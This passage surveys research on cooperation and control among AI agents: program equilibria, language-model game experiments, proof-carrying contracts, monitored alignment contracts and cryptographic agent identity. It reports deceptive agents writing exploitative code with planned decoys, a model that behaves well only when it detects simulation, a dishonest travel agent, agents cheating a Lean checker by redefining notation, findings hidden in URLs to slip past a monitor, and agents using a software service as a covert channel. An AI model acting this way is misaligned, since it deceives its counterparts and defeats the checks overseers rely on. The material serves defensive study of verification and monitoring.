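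Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that both FairBots hold back. Suppose a proof system can prove that a certain statement is true if it is provable. The theorem states that the system can then prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is "both FairBots hold back". If it has a proof, both programs will find the proof and hold back, which makes the statement true. The proof system can prove this from the programs' text, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both hold back. Both programs find that proof and hold back.

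No real program can search through infinitely many proofs, but the result also holds for programs that check every proof up to a large enough length. The two programs can be written in different languages.

Small changes to the rule can reverse the result. If a program holds back unless it can prove that the other will grab, two copies of it will both grab, even though its rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. The argument is the same, with the two actions swapped. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that this program also loses to a version of FairBot with limited proof length, which grabs while the program holds back.

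The main practical obstacle is that the other program may be too complicated to prove anything about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives large neural networks as an example.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead run the other program and copy its action, but two programs that did this would run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that, with a small probability ε, cooperates by holding back without running the other program, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. If both firms submit such a program, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a run that holds back without simulating. Every earlier run copies it, so both firms hold back. With ε = 0.1, a chain has ten runs on average.

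If firm B switches to a program that always grabs, firm A's program holds back with probability ε and grabs otherwise, so firm B gets 5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.4, less than the 3 it gets by cooperating. Firm B does better by always grabbing only if ε is above 1/2.

Occasional grabbing is harder to deter. If firm B's program holds back with probability q, firm A's holds back with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and firm B's average payoff is

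1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

This is highest at q = 1 only if ε is at most 1/3, so the real limit in the server example is 1/3. The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 for a game in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

Oesterheld also proved that these simulating programs and FairBots cooperate with each other, so the two firms wouldn't have to use the same method. Simulation also works on programs that nobody can interpret, as long as they can be run.

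Simulation is harder with three or more players because each program has to run at least two others, each of which runs at least two more. With a small ε, the number of runs grows exponentially. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which they use to coordinate how deep the simulations go. That stream is another trusted setup. They prove that without it, simulation cannot sustain every result that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

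### Language models as programmers

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can understand and write such programs. In the first test, 12 models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when random strings replaced nearly all the names in the code. Current models would probably do better.

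Agents running the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other in two games. One was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the server example, repeated ten times. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2. The agents rewrote their programs over ten stages, and before each rewrite they saw the opponent's previous program. The programs could also read the opponent's current code while running.

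Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. They had GPT-4o classify the strategies. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that often wrote programs designed to mislead. However, they didn't score much better than their opponents.

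In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent's program followed a fixed rule and planned to predict each of its moves. It also planned to hide the prediction with a decoy function and a false comment. The finished program predicted the opponent's moves but contained neither the decoy nor the comment. The case still shows that publishing code makes an agent easier to exploit if the code doesn't respond well to what its opponent might do.

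The researchers simulated how the three types of agent would spread, as CoopEval did for models, to find out which strategies would last. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle into being either all cooperative or all deceptive. The researchers call these results approximate program equilibria, but that overstates them, because the simulation compared only the average scores of three types of agent and did not check whether some other program could do better.

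It is also unclear how much the ability to read code mattered. The programs' use of their opponents' code peaked in the first stage and then fell sharply. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents moved towards simple versions of tit for tat, which doesn't require reading any code because it cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

The same doubt applies to a smaller test based on *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), which studies agents that cooperate when they are similar enough. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, but could not coordinate beforehand. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, though the instructions had also suggested tit for tat as a fallback.

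### Strategies in plain language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has an endowment of 60 and either splits it equally with the recipient or keeps it all. A language model called the oracle reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies for this recipient. Each of nine strategies played every strategy, including a copy of itself, in both roles, for a total of 81 decisions.

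Glass assumes that extra resources bring diminishing benefits, so an amount v is worth ln(1 + v). Taking is worth 4.11 to the dictator and nothing to the recipient, while sharing is worth 3.43 to each. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's benefit by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by about five times as much.

| Strategy | Rule for sharing | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Share if the recipient would share with me | 59.1 |
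| **Cooperation coalition** | Share with cooperators unless they are too generous | 59.0 |
| **Chivalry** | Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | Share with those who reciprocate | 56.3 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | Share with those who seem kind or cooperative | 55.6 |
| **Universalizability** | Share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.6 |
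| **Intelligence** | Share if the recipient's choices depend on its partner in a complex way | 52.9 |
| **Generous** | Always share | 48.1 |
| **Selfish** | Always take | 40.4 |

The two unconditional strategies came last. The exact ranking depends on which strategies Glass included, and cooperation's success depends on diminishing benefits. In Glass's model of how strategies spread, Selfish takes over if a share is worth less than half as much as the whole endowment.

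Two cooperative strategies can also conflict. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards selfish players by sharing with everyone. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. The two therefore take from each other, although both share with many cooperators and punish Selfish.

The rules do not always determine the oracle's answer. When two copies of Mirror meet, both sharing and both taking are consistent outcomes. In one published transcript, the oracle considered such a pair and concluded that they would share because reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat cooperate. The answer here depends on how a language model interprets the author's intentions, whereas for two FairBots it follows from Löb's theorem.

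Glass used Claude Opus 4.6 as the oracle and repeated the decisions with two other models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it on 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 on 78. This is good evidence that the documents were clear, but none was written to mislead the oracle, as a real competitor's might be. The oracle's decision also takes effect automatically, so no player can publish one strategy and follow another. Real agents would need some other assurance that the strategies they read are the ones that will be followed.

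### When a published program is a commitment

Firm B could publish a cooperative program and run a different one. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this would undo the benefits of transparency. Suppose each player can always switch to any action it prefers by substituting a program that looks the same to the other player. Then, if nobody chooses programs at random, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so both agents grab in the server example. Firm A therefore needs evidence of which program is running, which cryptographic tools discussed later can partly provide.

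The program must also control the action that matters. Firm B's published agent could limit its use of the server as its program specifies, while Firm B runs a second agent under another account that takes as much capacity as it can. The server's operator could prevent this by accepting requests only from the two published programs, but both firms would then have to trust the operator.

Even if the right program is running and in control, reading it may not reveal what it will do. Anyone who understands the copy rule can work out its action in every case, but nobody can generally do this for a large neural network by looking at its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A short script that calls a language model to choose its action is no easier to predict than the model itself. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research on the inner workings of models will help, but acknowledge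 that the gap between their small programs and language models is still large.

Testing a model is a weaker substitute for reading its program. If firm A sees only how firm B's model responds to certain test inputs, the model could behave differently on any other input. Tests and simulations deter cheating only if the model can't distinguish them from the real interaction. If firm B's model can detect that firm A's program is simulating it, it can hold back in the simulation and grab in the real interaction, which gives firm B a payoff of 5.

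But agents may not need to know everything about each other to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs in a prisoner's dilemma and varied how much each could learn about which program it faced. A program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the required confidence was 80%, full cooperation was impossible if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but became an equilibrium at 48%. When the required confidence was 50%, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough. These thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about some unproved cases, so they shouldn't be applied to real agents. But partial knowledge of each other could also help agents collude.

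### Bad equilibria remain

If both firms submit programs that always grab, neither gains by switching, because the other program will grab no matter what it reads. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any equilibrium without randomisation in the ordinary game remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. With full transparency, their eight programs had some equilibria with full cooperation, some with full defection, and one in which both players cooperated with probability 11/18.

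Transparency therefore makes cooperation possible but does not ensure that players choose it. In a simulation where successful programs spread, every population of the eight programs reached full cooperation. This result depends on the starting mixture including conditional cooperators. If everyone starts with a program that always grabs, a cooperative program has nobody to cooperate with.

Universal selfishness is an equilibrium in Glass's game too. Glass argues that authors who are unsure what others will submit should still avoid Selfish, since Cooperation coalition never does worse than Selfish against any of the nine strategies and sometimes does better. A similar argument favours FairBot over a program that always grabs, at least if the extra computation is negligible. FairBot gets 1 against a program that always grabs, the same as that program gets against a copy of itself, and 3 against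 another FairBot. The simulating program is slightly riskier because it sometimes cooperates outright, which lowers its average against a program that always grabs to 1 − ε.

Firms that avoid mutual defection may still divide the gains unfairly. Suppose firm A can publish its program first and cannot change it later. It could publish one that grabs half the time if firm B's program always holds back, and grabs all the time otherwise. Firm B's best response is to always hold back, which earns it 1.5 on average, because any other program would earn it at most 1. Both firms do better than if both grabbed, but most of the benefit goes to the firm that committed first.

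## Proof-carrying contracts

A firm can't predict what another firm's large neural network will do, even if it can read the program. It could instead check each action before it happens. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that does this. Before an agent can use a tool, for instance to make a payment or send a document, it must supply a mathematical proof that the tool call complies with an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

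Legal contracts mostly work by threatening a penalty after a breach. This threat is weak against an AI agent, which is not generally a legal person and may not care about penalties. Compensation also can't undo every harm, since no payment can make leaked passport details private again. The Airlock is meant to prevent the breach instead.

The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program arrives with a proof of its own safety, so that the recipient doesn't have to trust the author. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the untrusted agent finds the proof and the trusted Airlock only has to check it. The proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

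### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency's AI agent does the work, but the family can't inspect it, and it may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission.

The contract has three clauses, which must hold at every moment:

- The money committed to the trip, including fees, is at most 2,000 EUR.
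- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

In symbols, the clauses are: spent ≤ 2000, disclosed ⊆ {consulate}, and rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h.

The contract's goal is a confirmed booking for each of the three nights and a granted visa. The Airlock holds the agency's 300 EUR fee in escrow, separate from the travel budget, until the contract ends. It pays the agency only when the agent proves that it has reached the goal, and the family cannot veto the payment. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first, the Airlock refunds the family.

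No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties appoint an AI model as an expert and agree in advance to accept its verdicts. The model has a fixed prompt and rates hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock stores each rating and returns the same one if the agent asks again with the same evidence. The Airlock also keeps the passport. The agent can ask the Airlock to send it but never sees its contents.

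### One call from proposal to execution

Suppose the expert has rated Hotel Aurora an 8 and the agent has not yet spent anything. The agent wants to book Aurora for the first night at up to 900 EUR.

Every tool comes with a tool model, which describes everything that could happen while the tool runs, including failures, delays and changes made by other people. In a simplified tool model for booking, either nothing changes or the records gain a booking that commits 900 EUR.

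The Airlock combines the contract, the tool model and the information visible to the agent into a statement that the agent has to prove, called the obligation. Let C(s) mean that the clauses hold in state s, let v be what the agent can see, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that state s′ could occur during a call with input i that starts in state s. Leaving out delays, the obligation is:

For every state s of the running contract with View(s) = v and C(s), there is some s′ with D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C(s′).

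The obligation covers every state that matches the agent's view because the agent may not see everything. It also requires that some s′ exists. Otherwise, if the tool model described no outcomes for a call, the claim that every outcome keeps the clauses would be trivially true, and the call would pass without a real check.

The proof for Aurora has two cases. If nothing changes, the clauses still hold. If the booking is added to the records, they also hold, because the total of 900 EUR is below 2,000, the rating of 8 is above 7, and the passport has not moved.

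The agent sends the Airlock the call, the proof and the number of the view it relied on. The Airlock writes the obligation itself, because an agent could supply a trivial one. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents cheated a Lean submission system by redefining its notation to turn a hard statement into an obvious one. If the checker accepts the proof, the Airlock runs the call once, reads the new state and records the call and the state in a log that the family and the agency can read.

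The world can change while the agent looks for a proof, so the Airlock keeps running a short routine, the control step, between calls. This step can wait, correct a problem, or end the contract while it is still safe to do so. The agent states how many control steps its proof allows for, and the proof must cover any state that could arise during them. If more steps than that pass, the request expires.

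The Airlock has to intervene before an agent reaches its limit. Suppose a cloud-computing agent has a budget of 100 EUR, its jobs cost up to 2 EUR a minute, and stopping them takes up to five minutes. The Airlock must always keep 10 EUR in reserve for the shutdown. If it checks once a minute, it has to intervene as soon as the bill exceeds 88 EUR, because one more minute of waiting and five of shutdown could cost another 12 EUR.

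### Rejected calls and the final payment

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with a session in which the agency's agent is dishonest. The agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for 260 EUR. Belvedere has no rating yet, so the obligation is false, no correct proof of it exists, and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then asks the expert for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again to try to get a higher rating, but gets the same 5, and then turns to Aurora.

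Later the agent downloads its email and finds a message, supposedly from a visa office, that asks for the passport. The agent tries to send it, but the address is not the consulate's, so this obligation is false too and the Airlock blocks the call. The Airlock checked only what each call would do. It did not detect that the message was a trick, just as it did not detect the agent's interest in Belvedere.

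The agent also claims its fee too early, while the visa is still pending. The tool model for settlement describes outcomes only for states in which the goal holds, so the agent can't prove that the call has a possible outcome. Once the agent has booked the remaining nights, sent the passport to the consulate and received the visa, the same request succeeds, and the Airlock releases the 300 EUR.

### Why the clauses hold for a malicious agent

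The first theorem states that C(s(τ)) holds at every time τ from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The argument is by induction on operations. The Airlock starts the contract only in a state where the clauses hold. Each later operation is either a control step, which the contract's designers have proved safe in advance, or a call with an accepted proof. If the clauses hold when an operation begins, its proof shows that they hold in every state the tool model allows. If the tool model covers everything that can happen, the clauses hold throughout the operation and when the next one begins.

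This argument holds whatever the agent's motives are. A malicious agent can send any request, but the Airlock runs a call only if its proof is correct, and a correct proof exists only if the call satisfies the clauses.

A malicious agent could still try to act without using the tools. The Airlock therefore runs it in a sandbox with no outside access, except to the company that hosts its underlying model if the contract allows that. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that with perfect isolation, anything that can happen during a tool call could also happen if the agent were absent, so a designer can check the tools once without studying any particular agent.

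Another theorem covers how the contract ends. It can end in at most one of three ways:

- It never starts, because a condition such as the deposit of the escrow was not met.
- It settles, from a state in which the goal held.
- It terminates, after a control step found a reason such as a refused visa.

If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. The deadline is a clause that must hold during every tool call. A tool that might hang forever could never pass, so every tool needs a time limit.

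None of this ensures that the agent gets anything done. An agent that does nothing for 30 days breaks no clause, and the family gets its 300 EUR back but has no trip.

### When keeping the contract keeps the family safe

The first theorem is about the state, which only describes the world, but the family cares about the money that actually leaves its account. Two further conditions connect the state to the world. Fidelity means that the state s remains a true description of the world w, which Ciliberto and colleagues write as ρ(w, s). Adequacy means that the clauses are strong enough to give the intended protection, so ρ(w, s) and C(s) together imply Safe(w). If both conditions hold, Safe(w(τ)) is true at every moment of the contract.

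For the budget, fidelity requires that a ≤ u ≤ r for every payment, where r is the limit in the Airlock's records, u is the limit that the payment provider has approved, and a is the amount that merchants have charged. The total charged is then at most the total on record, which the clause keeps at or below 2,000 EUR.

The second inequality, u ≤ r, requires the Airlock to record each payment before it asks the provider to approve it, and never to delete the entry. If the Airlock recorded payments only when receipts arrived, the agent could order two payments of 1,500 EUR in quick succession, and each would look affordable because neither would be on record yet. The first inequality, a ≤ u, depends on the provider. If the provider lets merchants exceed a limit by 5%, the Airlock has to record that margin as well.

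Bookings are harder because a genuine confirmation shows only that the hotel sent it, and the hotel might still cancel. If the goal requires only that the hotels once confirmed three rooms, the agency can collect its fee even after a cancellation. If the goal requires that the hotels are holding the rooms when payment begins, someone has to vouch for the hotels, for instance through a commitment to hold each room until a stated time.

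### What the parties must trust

The parties don't have to trust each other's agents, but they do have to trust a fair number of other things.

| What must hold | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| **The proof checker accepts only correct proofs** | A bug lets the agent "prove" that Belvedere has a rating of 7 |
| **The Airlock runs the agreed software** | The host installs a version that skips some checks |
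| **The agent is isolated** | The agent gets hold of the family's card number and pays a hotel directly |
| **The tool models cover everything that can happen** | A booking site adds a fee that the tool model leaves out |
| **The records describe the world correctly** | A hotel cancels a room that the records list as held |
| **The control step acts in time** | The Airlock notices the deadline too late to close the contract |
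| **The expert judges well** | Flattering photos earn a bad hotel an 8 |

An incorrect rating from the expert doesn't contradict any theorem, because the clause concerns only the recorded rating, but the family still ends up in a bad hotel. Before they sign, both parties can use remote attestation to check which build of the software is running. They can also require several independent proof checkers to accept each proof, so that a bug in one checker is not enough to let an invalid proof through.

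Isolation is hard to do without. If the agent were left free, the tool models would have to cover anything it might do on its own. If it could overspend during any call, no call's obligation would be true, and the Airlock would reject everything. Isolation also has to cover where the agent's model runs, because if the agent sends what it sees to an outside company for processing, that company learns it too.

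The main advantage of this list is that no item depends on the agent, so the same checks work for every agent that uses the system. But several items depend on companies that have not signed the contract, such as the payment provider and the hotels. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording, for each assumption, either who is responsible for it and what evidence supports it, or that the parties knowingly accept the risk. Deposits or insurance could cover some failures, but the paper leaves the design of such arrangements to future work.

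### Rules without proofs

A simpler guard could enforce the travel contract without proofs by adding up the amounts, comparing the passport's recipient with the consulate's address, and looking up the hotel's rating. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that fixed rules tend to be too strict. For example, a rule that caps each night at 600 EUR keeps the budget but forbids a trip whose nights cost 900, 500 and 500 EUR, although the total is only 1,900. A guard that checked the running total, however, would allow that trip.

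Proofs are more useful when no program can decide in general whether a call satisfies the contract's clauses. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any safe rule based on the same information allows only calls whose obligation is true. Requiring a proof therefore never excludes a call that a safe rule would allow, as long as the agent can find the proof.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes contracts that use rules alone to constrain agents that test computer security by attacking a client's systems. An attack that is legitimate against the client would be a crime against anyone else, so the agents need firm limits rather than weaker abilities. In the paper's example, the agents may test any subdomain of example.com, but only with GET and HEAD web requests, which normally read data without changing it. They may make at most 10,000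 requests and may report findings only to the operator's dashboard.

A monitor checks every action before it happens and allows it only if the target is in scope, the contract permits this type of action, no rule forbids it, the total so far stays within the budget, and any declared disclosure goes to a permitted recipient. If a page redirects the agent to a similar address outside example.com, the monitor blocks the request. It also blocks the agent from following hidden instructions on another page to send its findings to an attacker's site.

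The main theorem is that, for every sequence P of proposed actions, the sequence of actions that the monitor lets through, Run(P), satisfies the contract C (written Run(P) ⊨ C). The proof is short because the monitor starts from an empty sequence and adds only actions that pass all five checks. As with the Airlock, the guarantee does not depend on the agent's intentions.

The theorem depends on what David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption, which requires the monitor to receive a correct description of every effect the contract covers before that effect happens. This is hard to ensure in practice. Web traffic is usually encrypted, so a monitor inside the operating system can't distinguish a GET request from one that changes data. The monitor has to be placed where it can read requests before they are encrypted, such as in the browser. If the agent acquires a tool that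 bypasses the monitor, the guarantee no longer applies. Inspecting tools in advance can't fully solve this, because no program can determine for every possible tool whether it will ever attempt something forbidden.

The description of each action also includes only the site and the type of request, not the page address or the contents. An agent could therefore hide its findings in the page address of a permitted request, and an attacker who controls that site could read them. David and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover such hidden messages. The Airlock has a similar weakness for information that the agent can see, unless the clauses and tool models account for every way of passing it on. The passport is better protected because its contents never reach the agent.

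An alignment contract limits only which actions happen, so someone still has to argue that the permitted actions have acceptable consequences. A proof-carrying contract also limits the consequences, but only if the tool models are accurate. For a small set of simple limits, the alignment contract is probably the better choice, since it requires no proofs and little computation.

### Whether agents can find the proofs

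Ciliberto and colleagues have built an implementation and checked their theorems in Lean, but they have not measured how often agents find the required proofs, how long it takes or what it costs. Their session with the dishonest agent is an illustration rather than an experiment.

Other projects suggest that AI agents could write the proofs such contracts need. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a page by the developers of the F* proof language, reports that AI agents have written hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs since late 2025. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 software libraries. The proofs for a hotel booking should be far simpler, but unlike proofs about a library, they are useful only while the room is available. Ciliberto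 and colleagues propose to save time with ready-made partial proofs for common operations such as payments.

Deciding what to prove is still difficult even when proofs take less work to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), two staff members of the verification company Runtime Verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. A checked proof covers only the specification it was written for, which in a proof-carrying contract is the contract itself.

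### Contracts that leave something out

Lawyers and economists have long known that almost no contract covers everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons. People can't foresee every situation, and drafting terms for those they do foresee takes effort. Some facts are impossible to prove to a court. Sometimes the parties leave gaps deliberately, because they expect to renegotiate or to let a judge decide later with better information. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

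Contracts between people work despite being incomplete, because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human worker, each rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't mention vases. The human's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the human walks around it, because the contract has an implied term against breaking things and ignoring that term could mean paying for the damage or losing the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need similar outside sources of norms. They want AI systems to be able to work out which norms apply in a given situation, rather than have designers build in one community's norms, which would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

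The Airlock supplies no implied terms. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. Their own travel contract has similar gaps, at least in the simplified form they present. The formal goal requires a hotel for each night but doesn't require the three hotels to be in the same city. The agency can favour hotels that pay it a commission, as long as they have a rating of 7 and fit the budget. No clause requires bookings to be refundable, and the agent booked Aurora while the visa was still pending. If the consulate had refused the visa, the family would have got its 300 EUR back but could have owed up to 2,000 EUR for rooms it couldn't use.

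Automatic payment could make such gaps worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result by Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that rewarding what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what isn't. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may teach to the test. The agency's fee depends only on three confirmations and a visa, so the contract gives the agency no reason to care about anything else.

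Ciliberto and colleagues propose several remedies. Parties could start from templates that others have reviewed. AI agents called formalizers could draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and search for outcomes that satisfy the contract but nobody would want. A formalizer might show the family a trip whose flight and hotel dates don't match and ask whether that is acceptable. The family would then fix the contract before signing.

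This would probably catch many common mistakes, though nobody has tested it. But the search can reveal a bad outcome only if the formal description includes the relevant facts, such as whether a booking is refundable. The parties could also ask the expert to judge, before payment, whether the trip as a whole is reasonable. The expert would then act more like a court, but much of the protection would depend on an AI model that the agency has a reason to mislead.

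The problem is less serious for limits than for goals, because a spending limit of 2,000 EUR is much easier to state than what makes a good holiday. A family could rely on the Airlock to cap its losses and on ordinary law for the rest, since the people and companies behind an agent may still be liable for what it does. But the family would have to sue after the Airlock had already paid the fee.

An Airlock would also enforce a contract that harms outsiders, such as a price-fixing deal between petrol stations. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts might need approval or disclosure before an Airlock enforces them, but they leave open who would decide.

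### One agent under one contract

Ciliberto and colleagues also show how to build a contract from parts. A capability module packages the tools for one service, such as payments, with their tool models and the evidence that the models are accurate. The composition theorem states that if each module's tool models and records are sound on their own, they remain sound when the modules are combined. The theorem assumes that using one module never changes another in a way that the other's tool models don't allow for. For example, a merchant may collect an earlier payment while a booking call is running, so the payment module's tool models have to allow for such charges even when the agent isn't using that module.

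Two payment modules that are sound separately become unsound when run together if they draw on the same bank account and each assumes that nothing else affects the balance. Someone therefore has to check each combination of modules. Canetti's composition theorem for cryptographic protocols gives a stronger guarantee, because it holds whatever other protocols are running.

The theorem covers one agent combining its tools under one contract, so it doesn't show that many agents under many contracts are safe together. Suppose the family hires two agencies for the same trip and gives each a budget of 2,000 EUR. Both agents can keep to their contracts while committing the family to a total of 4,000 EUR. The two hospital agents from Spera's theorem could each prove that every call complies with their own contract and still leak records together. Ciliberto and colleagues leave agents that share resources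 and chains of subcontracts to a second paper.

Alignment contracts go somewhat further, because one monitor can watch a whole team. In the security example, the limit of 10,000 requests applies to all the agents combined. An operator can also combine two contracts, such as the client's rules and the security firm's own policy, by keeping only what both allow and taking the lower of each pair of budgets. David and colleagues prove that any sequence of actions that satisfies the combined contract satisfies both originals, as long as the two contracts measure costs and disclosures in the same way. But monitoring a team this way requires a single monitor that sees every agent's actions, and agents that work for rival companies may not have one.

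## Cryptographic proof of an agent's identity, permissions and execution

Companies whose agents have no shared monitor can still ask each other's agents for evidence before dealing with them. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows who owns an agent and what its owner has allowed it to do. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes one that shows which model and tools produced an output.

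### Who holds which key

MAGIQ involves users, their agents, a certificate authority and a company called the Provider. The certificate authority vouches for public keys, as such authorities already do for websites, and the Provider keeps a registry of users and agents. Suppose Alice wants her agent to arrange a meeting with Bob's agent.

Alice registers herself first. Her software creates an identity key pair and obtains a certificate that links the public key to her username. The Provider confirms who she is through an outside login service and stores the certificate. Alice then registers her agent. Her software creates a key pair for the agent, signs the agent's name and public key with Alice's own key, and gives the agent its secret key. The Provider checks her signatures, makes sure no other agent has the same name or network address, and signs the new entry.

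| Holder of the secret key | What the holder signs with it |
|---|---|
| **User** | The agent's public key and address, and its message budgets |
| **Agent** | The message that opens a session |
| **Provider** | Registry entries and permissions to open a session |
| **Certificate authority** | Certificates for public keys |

Users, agents and the Provider each have a second key pair for connections encrypted with a version of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

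Bob's agent can now check the signature from Alice's agent against that agent's public key, and check Alice's signature on the key and her certificate. It learns whose agent it is dealing with even though Bob has never met Alice. But Alice's software created the agent's keys, so Bob's agent cannot tell from a signature whether Alice's agent or Alice herself signed.

### How MAGIQ enforces a user's policy

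Alice's policy specifies which agents her agent may deal with, how many sessions it may have with each, how many messages it may send per session, and how long it may stay active.

When Alice's agent asks to contact Bob's, the Provider checks that both users' policies allow it and that the agents have sessions left. If so, it deducts one session and returns a signed permission with the address and keys of Bob's agent.

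A hash chain, a technique also used in early schemes for tiny online payments, enforces the message budget. A hash function H turns any input into a short string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to an input. Suppose Alice allows three messages. Her agent picks a secret x₀ and computes x₁ = H(x₀), x₂ = H(x₁) and x₃ = H(x₂). Alice's software signs x₃ together with the number 3. The agent reveals x₂ with its first message, and Bob's agent confirms that H(x₂) = x₃. The agent reveals x₁ with the second message and x₀ with the third. It then has no values left to reveal, so Bob's agent refuses to continue.

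In MAGIQ, the input at each step also includes the step number, the session number and the recipient's name, so Alice's agent can't use the same chain with another recipient. Bob's agent has its own chain for replies. If Alice allows ten messages and Bob allows six, the limit is six.

The two agents also exchange random values when they open the session, and both compute a shared key from them. The sender uses this key to add a tag to every message, so the recipient can detect any change made in transit. Each agent checks the time limit against a network clock.

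All of this works only if at least one of the two agents is honest, because the honest agent does the checking. Two corrupted agents can ignore each other's budgets or communicate through another channel, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a service for installing software as a message board.

Some tasks need one agent, the orchestrator, to work with several others. Suppose Alice allows 40 messages in total, ten for each of four agents. Her agent prepares four hash chains. Alice's software builds a Merkle tree by hashing the four chain ends in pairs, then hashing the two results together. It signs only the final value instead of signing each end separately. To show that a chain belongs to the signed set, the orchestrator sends the recipient two other hashes from the tree, which the recipient combines with the end of the chain to recompute the signed value. The orchestrator cannot exceed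 40 messages, because Alice has approved only four chains of ten. In the basic version, it has to choose the four agents in advance.

### What the security proof covers

Avizheh and colleagues prove MAGIQ secure in Canetti's universal composability framework, so its guarantees hold whatever other protocols are running. The proof compares MAGIQ with an ideal process in which perfectly reliable parties register users, grant permissions, deliver messages privately and in order, and refuse any message that exceeds a budget.

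The theorem assumes a trusted setup consisting of secure connections, an honest certificate authority, a clock that everyone can read, and a random oracle. A random oracle is an imaginary function that returns a random output for each new input and the same output whenever anyone repeats that input. The real system uses the hash function SHA-256 instead, so the proof doesn't cover flaws in SHA-256.

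The proof also assumes that the users are honest and the Provider follows the protocol. A dishonest Provider could let agents contact each other against their owners' wishes, because nobody else checks the contact lists. It probably couldn't pass off a fake key as belonging to Bob's agent, because Bob signed the real one. Even an honest Provider learns who contacts whom, and Avizheh and colleagues do not analyse how much this reveals.

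Finally, the attacker must choose which agents to corrupt before they start communicating. This is a significant restriction for language models, because hidden instructions in a message could hijack an honest agent during a session. The message budget would probably still hold, since the hijacked agent would have no more chain values than before, but the theorem does not show this.

### What MAGIQ costs

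Avizheh and colleagues compared MAGIQ with SAGA, an earlier system based on conventional cryptography that two of them helped build. Registering a user or an agent with MAGIQ takes about 36 seconds on the user's computer because the signature scheme has to prepare a large tree of one-time keys, but this happens only once. After that, no step in opening a session takes more than 5 milliseconds of computing, and each message takes 0.03 milliseconds on either side.

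In a test with one agent in Europe, another in Asia and the Provider in the western United States, MAGIQ added 0.176 seconds to each task, compared with 0.165 for SAGA. The newer models tested took 7 to 30 seconds to do the same tasks, so the delay is hardly noticeable. With three agents, MAGIQ added 0.336 seconds.

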